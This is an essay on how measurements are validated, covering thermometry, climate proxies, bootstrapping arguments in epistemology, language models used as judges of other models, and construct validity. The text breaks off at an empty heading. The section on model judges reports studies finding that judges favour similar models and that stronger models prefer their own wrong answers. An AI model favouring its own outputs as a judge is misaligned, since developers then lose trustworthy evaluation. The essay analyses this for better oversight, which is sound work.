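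Before there were instruments, people judged temperature by touch. The earliest instruments, called thermoscopes, had no numbers and showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. People accepted them because the liquid moved in the expected direction when things felt hotter, and then began to use them to correct the feeling. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but the liquid in the thermoscope stays at the same height. People could then look for events that always happened at the same temperature, such as the melting of ice, and use them as fixed points for a numbered scale. Numbered thermometers later showed that water doesn't always boil at the same temperature, so experimenters had to specify that fixed point more carefully.

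In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to choose between the liquids by mixing hot and cold water. Equal weights of water at 0 and at 100 degrees should give water at 50, and mercury came closest to the expected readings. But this assumes that warming water by one degree takes as much heat near freezing as near boiling, and critics saw no reason to grant that. In the 1840s Victor Regnault used a test that assumed much less. If a type of thermometer measures temperature correctly, then two thermometers of that type have to agree. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air. His test could rule a type out, but it couldn't show that air was right, because instruments can agree with one another and all be wrong. (An instrument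 that people check only against itself has this problem in a worse form.)

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. To connect the definition with real thermometers, he and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from the ideal gas of the theory. They had to use ordinary thermometers for these measurements, and the results gave corrections to such thermometers.

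Chang calls this epistemic iteration. In each round, people use a standard that they know may be faulty to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the original. Nobody has to know the law at the start, because a rough version is enough if later rounds can expose its errors. Chang judges the process by whether the measurements become more precise, more consistent and more widely applicable, and he doesn't claim that it has to end at the truth. I think thermometry passes this modest test convincingly, because sensation, several different fluids and the theory of heat could each have contradicted the result.

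### Forward and inverse functions

Now that there are good thermometers, people can calibrate other instruments against them. Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, treats calibration as building a model of the measurement process, which relates the final state of the instrument (the "indication") to a feature of the object. A forward function *f* gives the indication *u* to expect for each value *v* of the target. People learn it from cases where they know *v* independently, and then invert it to get from an indication back to a value:

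$$u=f(v)\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=f^{-1}(u),\qquad \Delta v\approx\frac{\Delta u}{|f'(v)|}.$$

The last formula is the usual approximation for converting an uncertainty Δ*u* in the indication into an uncertainty Δ*v* in the target. If a needle turns 1.5 degrees for each litre, an uncertainty of 3 degrees in its position corresponds to an uncertainty of 2 litres. *Single-Use Calibration Intervals*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, notes that some authors call calibration "inverse prediction" for this reason.

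Some forward functions have no inverse. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, and then expands. A water thermometer therefore stands at about the same height at 2 °C as at 6 °C, and even a careful reader can't tell from the height which temperature it is.

An inverse function can also go wrong outside the range in which people learned it. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns, which were too hot for mercury, by how much small pieces of clay shrank. He linked his scale to the Fahrenheit scale at lower temperatures and extended the relation in a straight line. This method put the melting point of silver at about 2,600 °C, but the correct value is 962 °C. Chang calls the use of a measurement beyond its original range metrological extension, and Watkins (2024), in *Paleoclimate Proxies and the Benefits of Disunity*, argues that climate proxies extend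 thermometry into the past. Researchers calibrate shells or tree rings against thermometer records and apply the result to times without thermometers. To avoid assuming that the relation has always held, they also write simulations, called proxy system models, which start from a climate and calculate the trace that researchers would find today.

### Sealed glass and corrected shells

An instrument's indication *u* usually depends on confounding factors *c* as well as the target *v*, so a fuller forward function is *u* = *f*(*v*, *c*). In *Does a proxy measure up?*, Boudinot and Wilson (2020) argue that a climate proxy differs from an ordinary instrument in how people deal with these factors. Both require inference, although people often call thermometers direct and fossil shells indirect. Someone with a mercury thermometer infers the temperature from the height of a column. Air pressure affects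 the volume of mercury, so the manufacturer seals the mercury in glass. A gram of mercury on an open table also expands when the room gets warmer, but the observer has to allow for everything else that might have changed its volume.

They call a measurement "controlled" if people have built the instrument to remove all the known confounding factors. With a proxy, someone has to estimate those factors separately and correct for them afterwards. (This is a narrower sense of "proxy" than the one in which a fuel gauge is a proxy for fuel.) In an essay of his own, Wilson calls such corrections vicarious control, and says that the more of them a measurement needs, the more of a proxy it is. He thinks a measurement's reliability depends on how well people have dealt with the confounding factors, whether through the instrument's design or through later calculation, so proxies aren't unreliable in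 principle.

Researchers can sometimes measure the confounding factors, and sometimes have to infer them from similar cases, for example by estimating what seawater was like 100 million years ago from what today's ocean would be like without ice caps. Boudinot and Wilson worry most about proxies supported only by a correlation. Their example is TEX86, a ratio of fatty molecules that certain marine microbes leave in the sediment. In 2002 researchers found that the ratio correlated with sea surface temperature and proposed using it to estimate the temperature of ancient seas. But the microbes mostly live well below the surface, and samples from different regions gave different calibrations. Later experiments showed that the ratio also responds to nutrients, oxygen and the microbes' stage of growth. One of the processes involved happens to correlate with temperature in most of today's oceans,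 but researchers can't assume that it did in ancient ones.

### One part in a thousand

The oxygen isotope thermometer started with a prediction from theory. In a lecture in December 1946, the chemist Harold Urey explained that shells should contain more of the heavy isotope, oxygen-18, when they form in colder water. Researchers express the amount as δ<sup>18</sup>O, which compares the ratio *R* of oxygen-18 to oxygen-16 in the sample with the ratio in a standard, in parts per thousand (per mil):

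$$\delta^{18}\mathrm{O}=\left(\frac{R_{\text{sample}}}{R_{\text{standard}}}-1\right)\times 1000.$$

Samuel Epstein and others in Urey's group then measured the relation. Wilson quotes the calibration equation they published in 1951, which gives the temperature in degrees Celsius:

$$T=14.8-5.41\,\delta^{18}\mathrm{O}.$$

A shell with a δ<sup>18</sup>O of 0 therefore formed at 14.8 °C, and one with a δ<sup>18</sup>O of 1 formed at 9.4 °C, which is 5.4 °C colder. Urey had calculated from thermodynamics that δ<sup>18</sup>O should change by 4.4 per mil between 0 and 25 °C, which is 5.7 °C for each per mil. Theory and experiment differed by only about 5 per cent, which is good evidence that temperature affects the shells in this way.

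But the equation contains nothing about the seawater. Shells take their oxygen from the water, so if the water becomes 1 per mil heavier, the shells do too, near enough. Suppose this happens while the sea stays at 14.8 °C. The δ<sup>18</sup>O of new shells rises from 0 to 1, and a researcher who doesn't know about the water will report that the sea cooled by 5.4 °C, when it didn't cool at all. An error of 0.1 per mil in the laboratory would have cost only half a degree. To get the right answer, the researcher has to subtract the change in the water first:

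$$T=14.8-5.41\,\big(\delta^{18}\mathrm{O}_{\text{shell}}-\Delta_{\text{water}}\big).$$

Urey knew that the composition of the water mattered, and called its local variation the greatest difficulty for accurate measurement. It also changes across the whole ocean when ice caps grow. Light water evaporates more easily, and heavy water rains out sooner on the way to the poles, so polar ice is light and the ocean left behind is heavy. (Geochemists now think that the ocean was about 1 per mil heavier at the height of the last ice age than it is today.)

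In 1955 Cesare Emiliani applied the method to cores from the sea floor and concluded that the temperature of equatorial oceans had varied by as much as 6 °C over the ice ages. By the 1951 equation, 6 °C corresponds to a change of 1.1 per mil, and each tenth of a per mil that was due to ice makes the estimate about half a degree too high. Nicholas Shackleton argued in 1967 that much of the apparent warming was the effect of isotopically light polar ice melting back into the ocean. This confounding factor is easy to miss because ice volume changes along with temperature. Heavy shells did come from cold periods, so a researcher who checked only for that relationship would have found nothing wrong.

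Since the 1990s, researchers have been able to use the amount of magnesium in the same kind of shell to estimate the temperature separately, and so work out the composition of the water. Suppose a shell's oxygen is 1.5 per mil heavier than a modern shell's, and its magnesium indicates water 2.7 °C colder. The cold accounts for 2.7/5.41, or 0.5 per mil, so the water's composition must account for the other 1.0.

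### When trees stopped following the thermometer

Researchers can correct for a confounding factor only if they know about it. Near the cold northern limit of forests, trees tend to grow wider rings and denser late-season wood in warm summers. Tree-ring researchers calibrate these features against weather records and use older wood to estimate the temperature of earlier centuries. Briffa, Schweingruber and colleagues (1998), in *Reduced sensitivity of recent tree-growth to temperature at high northern latitudes*, compared wood density with summer temperature at hundreds of sites. Averaged over large regions, the two had followed each other closely. In the second half of the twentieth century, their long-term trends diverged, with density falling while temperatures did not.

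This is known as the divergence problem. In *Thresholds for warming-induced growth decline*, D'Arrigo, Kaufmann and colleagues (2004) fitted a straight line to pre-1965 ring widths and temperatures from a site near the treeline in the Yukon. The line predicted wider rings than the trees grew from 1965 to 1999. An upside-down U-shaped curve fitted better, with growth peaking at an average July and August temperature of 11.3 °C, and summers since the 1960s had consistently been warmer than that. If this curve is right, the tree has the same fault as the water thermometer, because a narrow ring could come from a cold summer or a hot one.

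The trees don't all respond the same way, however. Wilmking, Juday and colleagues (2004) sampled 1,558 white spruces at 13 treeline sites in Alaska and found that hot Julys reduced the growth of 40 per cent of them, while warm springs increased the growth of another 36 per cent. Besides heat and drought, researchers have suggested that the divergence could come from air pollution reducing sunlight, later snowmelt in some places, damage to the ozone layer and, in part, the statistical methods used to remove the effect of a tree's age. A 2008 review by D'Arrigo and colleagues found no single cause that explained the divergence at all the sites.

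If some trees' growth doesn't reflect today's warmth, it may not have reflected past warm periods either, and researchers would then underestimate how warm those periods were. Cook, Esper and D'Arrigo (2004) found some evidence against this. Trees further south didn't diverge from temperature in the same way, and the northern and southern trees had similar growth patterns in earlier centuries. This suggests that the problem is new, although relatively few records go back to the Middle Ages.

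The correlation was real, and researchers had confirmed it in decades of weather data, but it depended on conditions that then changed. In Dretske's terms, they had treated a condition that could vary as a fixed channel condition. Optimisation didn't cause the failure, since no one rewarded foresters for wide rings. More samples of the same kind didn't help, because averaging over hundreds of sites removes errors that differ between sites but not the error they share.

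### Should proxies correct one another?

One safeguard is to use different kinds of proxy and see whether they agree. Watkins discusses an argument by Martin Vezér that several proxies are unlikely to agree on a claim about the past climate if the claim is false. How unlikely depends on where their errors come from. Suppose each of two proxies has a one in ten chance of wrongly indicating a cold century. If the errors have unrelated causes, both proxies will be wrong together one time in a hundred. If a single cause produces both errors, both will be wrong one time in ten, and the second proxy adds no evidence. Tree rings and fossil shells make a good pair by this standard because drought can cause errors in tree-ring readings and seawater composition can cause errors in shell readings, but neither causes errors in both.

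Watkins argues that leaving proxy records uncombined preserves this independence and helps researchers control errors in the records. Researchers could adjust the calibration of each proxy until it fitted the others, which might make all of them more precise, but she finds that they generally calibrate each proxy only against thermometers. The one exception she found is a study comparing plant and mammal fossils as evidence of ancient rainfall in Europe, which suggested mutual adjustment because some of the mammals have no clear living counterparts to calibrate against. If researchers routinely adjusted proxies to fit each other, she argues, agreement between them would no longer be surprising, and errors of unknown size would spread from one record to another. She also sees risks in averaging records, since an average of polar and tropical temperatures means little and uneven sampling can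 easily skew it.

Thermometers improved because people kept using them to correct one another. Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath as often as he liked, so if a correction was bad, the next experiment could show it. Researchers can't repeat an ice age, so once they have adjusted two climate proxies to fit each other, there may be nothing left to test them against.

Still, researchers who use magnesium to work out the composition of the seawater can no longer count agreement between magnesium and oxygen as evidence for the temperature, because they have already used the magnesium to interpret the oxygen. But they gain an estimate of the amount of ice, which neither measurement would have given them alone. Keeping proxies apart in this way seems worthwhile when researchers know that a confounding factor is large and have no other way to measure it.

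Separate records aren't necessarily independent. Watkins's example is a graph in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which shows two reconstructions of global temperature from 60 million to 1 million years ago as separate lines. Both rely on δ<sup>18</sup>O in shells from the sea floor, and on cores from the same drilling programmes. If researchers have misjudged the effect of ice, both lines could be wrong in the same way.

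Watkins extends her argument to databases. She looked at 23 coral datasets in a large public archive that use the ratio of strontium to calcium to estimate sea temperature, and found calibration information for only eight. She suggests that these gaps may be useful because they discourage people from combining data with poorly understood errors, but she leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the risks. I find this less convincing than her argument about independence. Two coral records can disagree just because researchers converted the same ratios into temperatures with different equations, and nobody can check for this without the equations.

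## Can a proxy's own record show that it is reliable?

Regnault could put a second thermometer in the same bath, but a driver may have only one fuel gauge and nothing to compare it with. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described such a driver, Roxanne, who tests her gauge against itself. The gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never looked into this and has no reason either to believe it or to doubt it. As Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, tells the story, she can't see into the tank and doesn't remember whether she filled it recently. On the first day she looks at the gauge and reasons:

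1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So the reading matches the tank.

The next day the gauge reads a quarter, so she believes the tank is a quarter full and counts another match. After ten days she has ten matches out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Vogel called this bootstrapping. Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge, because her belief about the tank came from the gauge. Philosophers disagree about which step is mistaken, and some well-known theories seem to imply that none of them is.

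### The trouble for reliabilism

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that mostly produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* traces the modern debate to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman, and Beddor's *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026) still counts the theory among the leading accounts of justification. One attraction is that, on this view, people can have justified beliefs about what they see without first studying how eyes work.

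But Roxanne seems to pass the same test at every step. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. She deduces that the reading matches the tank, and after ten matches she concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable. Reliabilists usually add that a belief isn't justified if the person has evidence against it or against its source. This doesn't help, as Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me*, because Roxanne has no evidence against the gauge, only a lack of evidence for it.

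Roxanne's reasoning is no better without the induction from ten cases, as a version from Titelbaum shows. Suppose she already knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. She reads it once, concludes that it matched the tank on that occasion, and deduces that it is always right.

A reliabilist could reply that bootstrapping as a whole is an unreliable process, since people who do the same with broken gauges end up believing that those gauges work. Briesen defends this reply in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*. But Roxanne's reasoning belongs to many types of process, some unreliable ("checking an instrument against itself") and some possibly reliable ("drawing conclusions from this particular gauge"). Briesen answers that reliabilists have to solve this problem anyway. To judge whether someone who recognises a maple through a window does so reliably,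 they need a principle for choosing whether to assess her skill with maples or, say, everyone's skill at identifying trees behind obstructions. He is right that the problem isn't new, but until someone solves it, reliabilists have no principled way to say that Roxanne's reasoning is of the unreliable type.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem arises for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the person has reason to think the source reliable. For example, some philosophers hold that if a table looks red to you, you are justified in believing it is red unless you have reason for doubt. In *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010), Cohen imagines someone who has no idea whether his colour vision works and has a friend hold up coloured cards. The first card looks red, so he believes it is red and notes that his colour vision worked.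 He does the same with the second card, which looks green, and with the rest. By the end he has a perfect score, although nobody has told him the colour of any of the cards.

Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it would prevent bootstrapping. But to find out whether a source is reliable, we need to know that some of the information we get from it is true, and that knowledge must also come from a source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* connects this with what ancient sceptics called the problem of the criterion. If we need another source to confirm each one, we either reason in a circle or never start. James Van Cleve has argued that a theory can rule out bootstrapping only if it leads to scepticism, in which case we might have to put up with bootstrapping.

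### Alston's crystal ball

William Alston was willing to accept some arguments that use a source's own record to show that it is reliable. The simplest way to show that sense perception is reliable is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many are true. But to check whether there was a cup on the table, someone has to look again, touch it, or ask another person who looked. We therefore take the reliability of perception for granted when we accept the argument's premises. Alston called this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circularity because "perception is reliable" isn't itself one of the premises.

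Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion. If perception is in fact reliable, and a belief needs only a reliable source to be justified, then the premises are justified and the conclusion follows by induction.

Alston also saw that this is little help to anyone deciding which sources to trust. A crystal-ball gazer could correctly say that if crystal balls are reliable, their track record can show it. Alston compared the argument to being offered "a stone instead of bread". His defence is most plausible for perception, memory and reasoning, because we have nothing more basic to check them with, whereas Roxanne could check her fuel gauge with a dipstick.

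### Where does Roxanne go wrong?

Titelbaum argues that Roxanne has set up a "no-lose investigation", in which she could gain support for her conclusion but couldn't lose any. Before she starts, she has no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable, and she knows that nothing she is going to do could justify her in believing that it is unreliable. If the theory that permits her reasoning is true, and she knows that it is, she also knows that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so.

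His other example is a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to talk about his conquests all evening, telling true stories if he has any and inventing convincing ones if he doesn't. Even if the jester is a ladies' man and every story is true, the stories shouldn't convince the king, because he would have heard equally convincing ones if the jester weren't.

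Someone who drills for oil where there happens to be plenty of it is also certain to find it, in one sense, but he doesn't know that in advance. Titelbaum's conditions are therefore about what the investigator knows beforehand. They explain well why Roxanne's project is pointless, but don't identify a step at which she should have stopped.

Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule, No Feedback, that blocks this reasoning. As Cohen summarises it, when someone reasons from premises to an intermediate conclusion and from there to a final one, the last inference fails if the premises alone don't support the final conclusion. Roxanne observes only the needle's positions, which don't by themselves support the claim that the gauge is reliable, so she can't reach that claim through beliefs about the tank.

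Cohen objects that the rule applies too early. The fact that a card looks red doesn't by itself support the claim that its apparent colour matches its real colour. Under No Feedback, then, someone could be justified in believing that a card looks red and is red, but not that the two colours match. That seems absurd, since the match follows immediately from those two beliefs.

Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, call Weisberg's blanket ban "unwarranted and unwelcome" and argue that more modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's reasoning. They draw on older work in the philosophy of science, including Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980), which allowed scientists to use part of a theory in testing that same theory, as long as the data could have counted against it. Thermometry gives some reason to want such an exception. Joule and Thomson used ordinary thermometers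 to work out corrections to ordinary thermometers. Unlike Roxanne's readings, which couldn't conflict with anything, theirs could have conflicted with the theory.

Barnett puts the mistake at the second step, when Roxanne first believes that the tank is full. He argues, with some qualifications, that there is nothing specially wrong with using a doubtful source to assess itself. It is wrong to trust a doubtful source fully about anything, including itself. How far to trust it depends on what he calls its expected reliability, which is an average over the possible levels of reliability, weighted by how likely each one is:

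$$ER=\sum_n P(\text{the source is }n\%\text{ reliable})\times n\%.$$

If you think a source that answers yes-or-no questions is equally likely to be always right or guessing, its expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50%, or 75%. If the source predicts rain and you have no other evidence about the weather, you should be 75% confident that it will rain.

If you are 75% confident in each answer, you can ask any number of questions without bootstrapping. After a long series, either all the answers are right or about half are, and 75% confidence in each is consistent with the two being equally likely. Suppose instead that you were 90% confident in each answer. If *x* is your confidence that all of them are right, then *x* + ½(1 − *x*) = 0.9, so *x* = 0.8. Your confidence in the source would have risen from 50% to 80% without your checking any of its answers.

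This also deals with an example that Barnett adapts from Weisberg. Charles knows that his barometer is either fairly reliable or perfect. Each day he becomes certain that what it indicates is true, and after a hundred days he decides that it must be perfect. His mistake is to be certain when the barometer's expected reliability is below 100%. Requiring him to know that the barometer is reliable wouldn't prevent this mistake, because he already knows that.

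Barnett's account seems the most useful for someone with a real instrument, because it gives a degree of confidence as well as a verdict on Roxanne. But it needs a starting probability that the source is reliable. Experience with other cars can provide one for a fuel gauge, but it is hard to see what could provide one for perception as a whole, so the problem of the criterion remains.

### What a dipstick adds

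Bayes' theorem shows why Roxanne's ten matches count for nothing. Let *W* mean that the gauge works and *M* that she records a match. Then

$$\frac{P(W\mid M)}{P(\text{not }W\mid M)}=\frac{P(M\mid W)}{P(M\mid \text{not }W)}\times\frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not }W)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds, before Roxanne looks, that the gauge works. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, is how much the match should change those odds. Roxanne records a match whatever the needle does, so both probabilities in the likelihood ratio are 1, and a match doesn't change the odds. If she started at 50%, she is still at 50% after ten matches or ten thousand.

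Unlike Roxanne's record, ten real matches would be evidence that the gauge works. Barnett supposes that the gauge has five possible readings. If a broken gauge picked one at random each day, it would be right ten days in a row about once in ten million times. Roxanne's record looks impressive because it has the same form as a record of real matches.

(She might notice something odd even without a dipstick, such as a needle that goes up while she is driving. If she doesn't, that is slight evidence that the gauge works. But then she is checking the gauge against what she knows about how cars use fuel.)

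Now give her a dipstick. It isn't perfect, and a broken gauge will sometimes be right by luck. Suppose that the two agree 95% of the time if the gauge works and 25% of the time if it doesn't. Each agreement multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.25, which is 3.8. Starting from even odds, three agreements give

$$3.8^3\approx 54.9,\qquad \frac{54.9}{54.9+1}\approx 98\%.$$

Her confidence would rise to 79% after the first agreement and 94% after the second. A disagreement multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.75, or 1/15, so a disagreement on the first check would have lowered her confidence from 50% to about 6%. Even after three agreements, one disagreement would bring it back down to 79%.

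Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that once we know whether the gauge works, the result of one check doesn't make the result of another more or less likely. Suppose the needle has jammed at half and the tank happens to be half full. If Roxanne dips the tank three times without moving the car, she will get three agreements, because all three depend on the same coincidence. If the later dips only repeat the result of the first, she should stop at 79%. She would do better to check on different days, with the tank at different levels.

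The dipstick also has to be independent of the gauge. If someone marked it by copying the gauge's readings, it will match the gauge even if the gauge is badly calibrated.

### When one language model judges another

Developers often need to assess thousands of answers from a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and people read slowly. So they give the answers to another language model and ask it which ones are correct, or which of two is better. The second model is called a judge. (A reward model is a judge of a special kind, and training a chatbot to raise its scores causes further problems.)

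A developer who counts a model's answer as correct whenever the same model repeats it is checking the model against itself, as Roxanne does with her fuel gauge. A judge model from another company seems more independent, like a dipstick. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the two models may have learned the same mistakes.

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct, and a judge approves 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 92% of the approved answers are correct (0.72/0.78). If the judge shares many of the model's mistakes, it may approve 60% of the wrong answers, and the figure falls to 86%. If it approves 90% of them, the figure is 80%, the same as for all answers, so the developer learns nothing from an approval.

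As with climate proxies, using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges of the better kind make independent errors, an answer they all approve has a 99% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 92%, the same as with one judge, if the three always give the same verdict.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (If they had picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time.) Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.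 So a developer who replaces a weak judge with a strong one may get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones that the judged model also makes.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of two models by how much their mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. When models judged other models, they gave higher scores to those more similar to themselves. This extends an earlier finding, called self-preference, that judges tend to favour their own answers.

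When a strong model prefers its own answer, it may be right, because that answer may be the better one. To separate justified from mistaken self-preference, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers could be checked without a judge. Models that gave better answers were also better judges, and much of their preference for their own answers was correct. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. Having the judge write out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced this problem. These results are a reason to check judges separately on the questions they get wrong, because an average over all questions can hide their errors there.

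### How many human labels?

People can restore an independent check by labelling some of the answers themselves. If *s* is the share of correct answers that a judge approves, *f* the share of wrong answers that it approves, and *A* its overall approval rate, then the model's true accuracy is

$$a=\frac{A-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, the judge approves 78% of the answers, and the formula gives the correct accuracy of 80%. But suppose the developer measured those rates on another model's answers, and the judge actually approves 60% of this model's mistakes. Then *A* is 84%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 90%, ten points too high. The labeled answers therefore have to come from the model being assessed, because the judge's approval rates, like a correlation between proxy and target, can differ from one population to another.

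A developer who labels 500 randomly chosen answers from this model can estimate its accuracy from the labels alone, with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Adding the judge's verdicts on a very large number of unlabelled answers reduces the number of labels needed for the same precision. With the best simple correction, that number is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The developer would need about 330 labels with the judge that approves 30% of the wrong answers, and about 450 with the one that approves 60%.

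Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A developer who would otherwise need 500 labels would still need at least 250, however many answers the judge evaluated. This limit matters most for the newest models, because a developer who has just trained the best model available has no better one to judge it with.

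## When does a test score measure what it is named after?

Roxanne can dip her tank to find its level, and a developer can ask people to label a model's answers to factual questions, but nobody can check anxiety, intelligence or reasoning ability so directly. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct, and say that a test has construct validity if its scores measure the construct it is meant to measure. They have argued since the 1950s about what this requires, and people who test AI models now face the same question.

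### A network of predictions

An employer who finds that scores on a block-moving test predict how well people work doesn't need to know what the test measures. A spelling test can be validated differently, by showing that its words are a fair sample of the words pupils should be able to spell. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the remaining cases, in which the tester has neither an outcome to predict nor an agreed list to sample from.

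Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other things, at least some of them observable. They called these connected laws a nomological network. To validate a test of anxiety, a psychologist uses the current theory of anxiety to predict what the scores should and shouldn't correlate with, then checks those predictions against data.

In their example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the psychologist only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. If she claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone can object that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. So she collects more evidence. The scores correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and 0.68 with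 an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, though they should if X measured ambition. These weak correlations matter as much as the strong ones because they count against the rival explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to say how far a test measures its construct, and they showed how to set rough limits on the share of the variation in scores that the construct explains. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then, leaving random error aside, at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity, so creativity can explain at most 84 per cent. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory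 puzzle that needs some creativity, that suggests creativity explains at least 0.60², or 36 per cent. The true share therefore seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent, though the lower limit is tentative because the test and the puzzle might have something other than creativity in common.

On this view, a test fails when predictions about it keep failing. A single failed prediction could mean that the test doesn't measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was poor. A psychologist who trusts the test may revise the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl required her to check the revised theory on new data, so that she couldn't just fit it to existing results.

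They also described a legitimate kind of bootstrapping. People first accepted the Binet intelligence scale because it tended to agree with teachers' judgements of their pupils. Later, if a child scored 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists trusted the score and looked for what had misled the teachers. People came to trust thermometers over their sense of touch in the same way. Unlike in Roxanne's case, both of these measures could have failed their early checks.

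Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that many researchers use the term "construct validity" but few use such networks to quantify it, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Should the consequences count?

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret and use test scores, so a test can't be valid or invalid on its own. The same arithmetic test might be a sound measure for one group of pupils and a poor one for another.

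Samuel Messick described two main ways for a test to go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct, which is the skill or trait it is meant to measure. An arithmetic test that contains only addition has this problem. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, long word problems make an arithmetic test too hard for pupils who can calculate but read poorly, and a reading test is too easy for pupils who already know the passage. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant in a test of calculation but belongs in a test of mathematical communication.

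Messick is best known for adding the consequences of testing to the evidence for validity. Suppose a school uses an arithmetic test to choose pupils for an advanced class, and few recent immigrants get in. If they could do the arithmetic but couldn't read the questions, the test is at fault and the result counts against its validity. If their earlier schools taught them less arithmetic, the scores are accurate, and Messick would treat the result as a problem of social policy. A bad outcome is therefore a reason to look for a fault in the test, but doesn't by itself show that the test is invalid. Messick also thought a judgement of validity should cover whether the scores justify the action people base on them.

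Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, object that this combines three separate questions: whether the test measures the attribute, what evidence we have that it does, and whether we should use it. A good answer to one can't make up for a bad answer to another. An intelligence test doesn't become more accurate because its use has helped society, and a cruel policy isn't excused because the test it relies on is accurate. They would use "validity" only for the first question.

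This objection is convincing about how to report results. Someone who reads only that a test is "valid" in Messick's broad sense can't tell whether it measures well or whether its users chose a good purpose. But the objection doesn't weaken his practical advice, because in the example of the advanced class, the consequence led people to discover the reading problem.

### Does the attribute cause the score?

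Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because changes in temperature make the mercury expand and contract.

A test can fail to meet this definition in two ways. The attribute it is named after may not exist, in which case nothing could measure it. Or the attribute may exist but not affect the scores. Children's shoe sizes, for example, correlate with their vocabulary because both increase with age. But learning new words doesn't make a child's feet grow, so shoe size isn't a valid measure of vocabulary, however strong the correlation.

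Cronbach and Meehl could reply that a good network would also show that shoe size does not measure vocabulary. Among children of the same age, the correlation between the two should mostly disappear, while scores on a real vocabulary test would still correlate with vocabulary. The two approaches will therefore often give the same verdict, but they lead to different research. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the attribute affects the answers, for instance by finding out what mental steps a person takes between reading a question and answering it, instead of collecting correlations with other attributes.

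The causal definition is demanding because it requires a single attribute that causes the scores, and "reasoning ability" may be a label for a mixture of skills. Borsboom and Wijsen admit that many educational tests have this problem but think it is no reason to relax the definition. As it stands, though, the definition doesn't require the attribute to be the only cause of the scores, or even the main one. Oxygen isotopes in shells are a valid measure of sea temperature by this definition, although a researcher who forgets that ice caps also affect the isotopes can be wrong by several degrees. Anyone who uses a score therefore also needs to know how much other causes affect it.

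The three positions lead to different questions about the exam whose scores a ministry tied to school funding. Cronbach and Meehl would check whether high scorers still do well at other things that require learning, such as next year's course. Borsboom and colleagues would ask whether pupils' scores still differ because they have learned different amounts, or because some schools drill them in the usual question types. Messick would ask about both, and also whether it is defensible to fund schools based on their scores.

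### Four correlations

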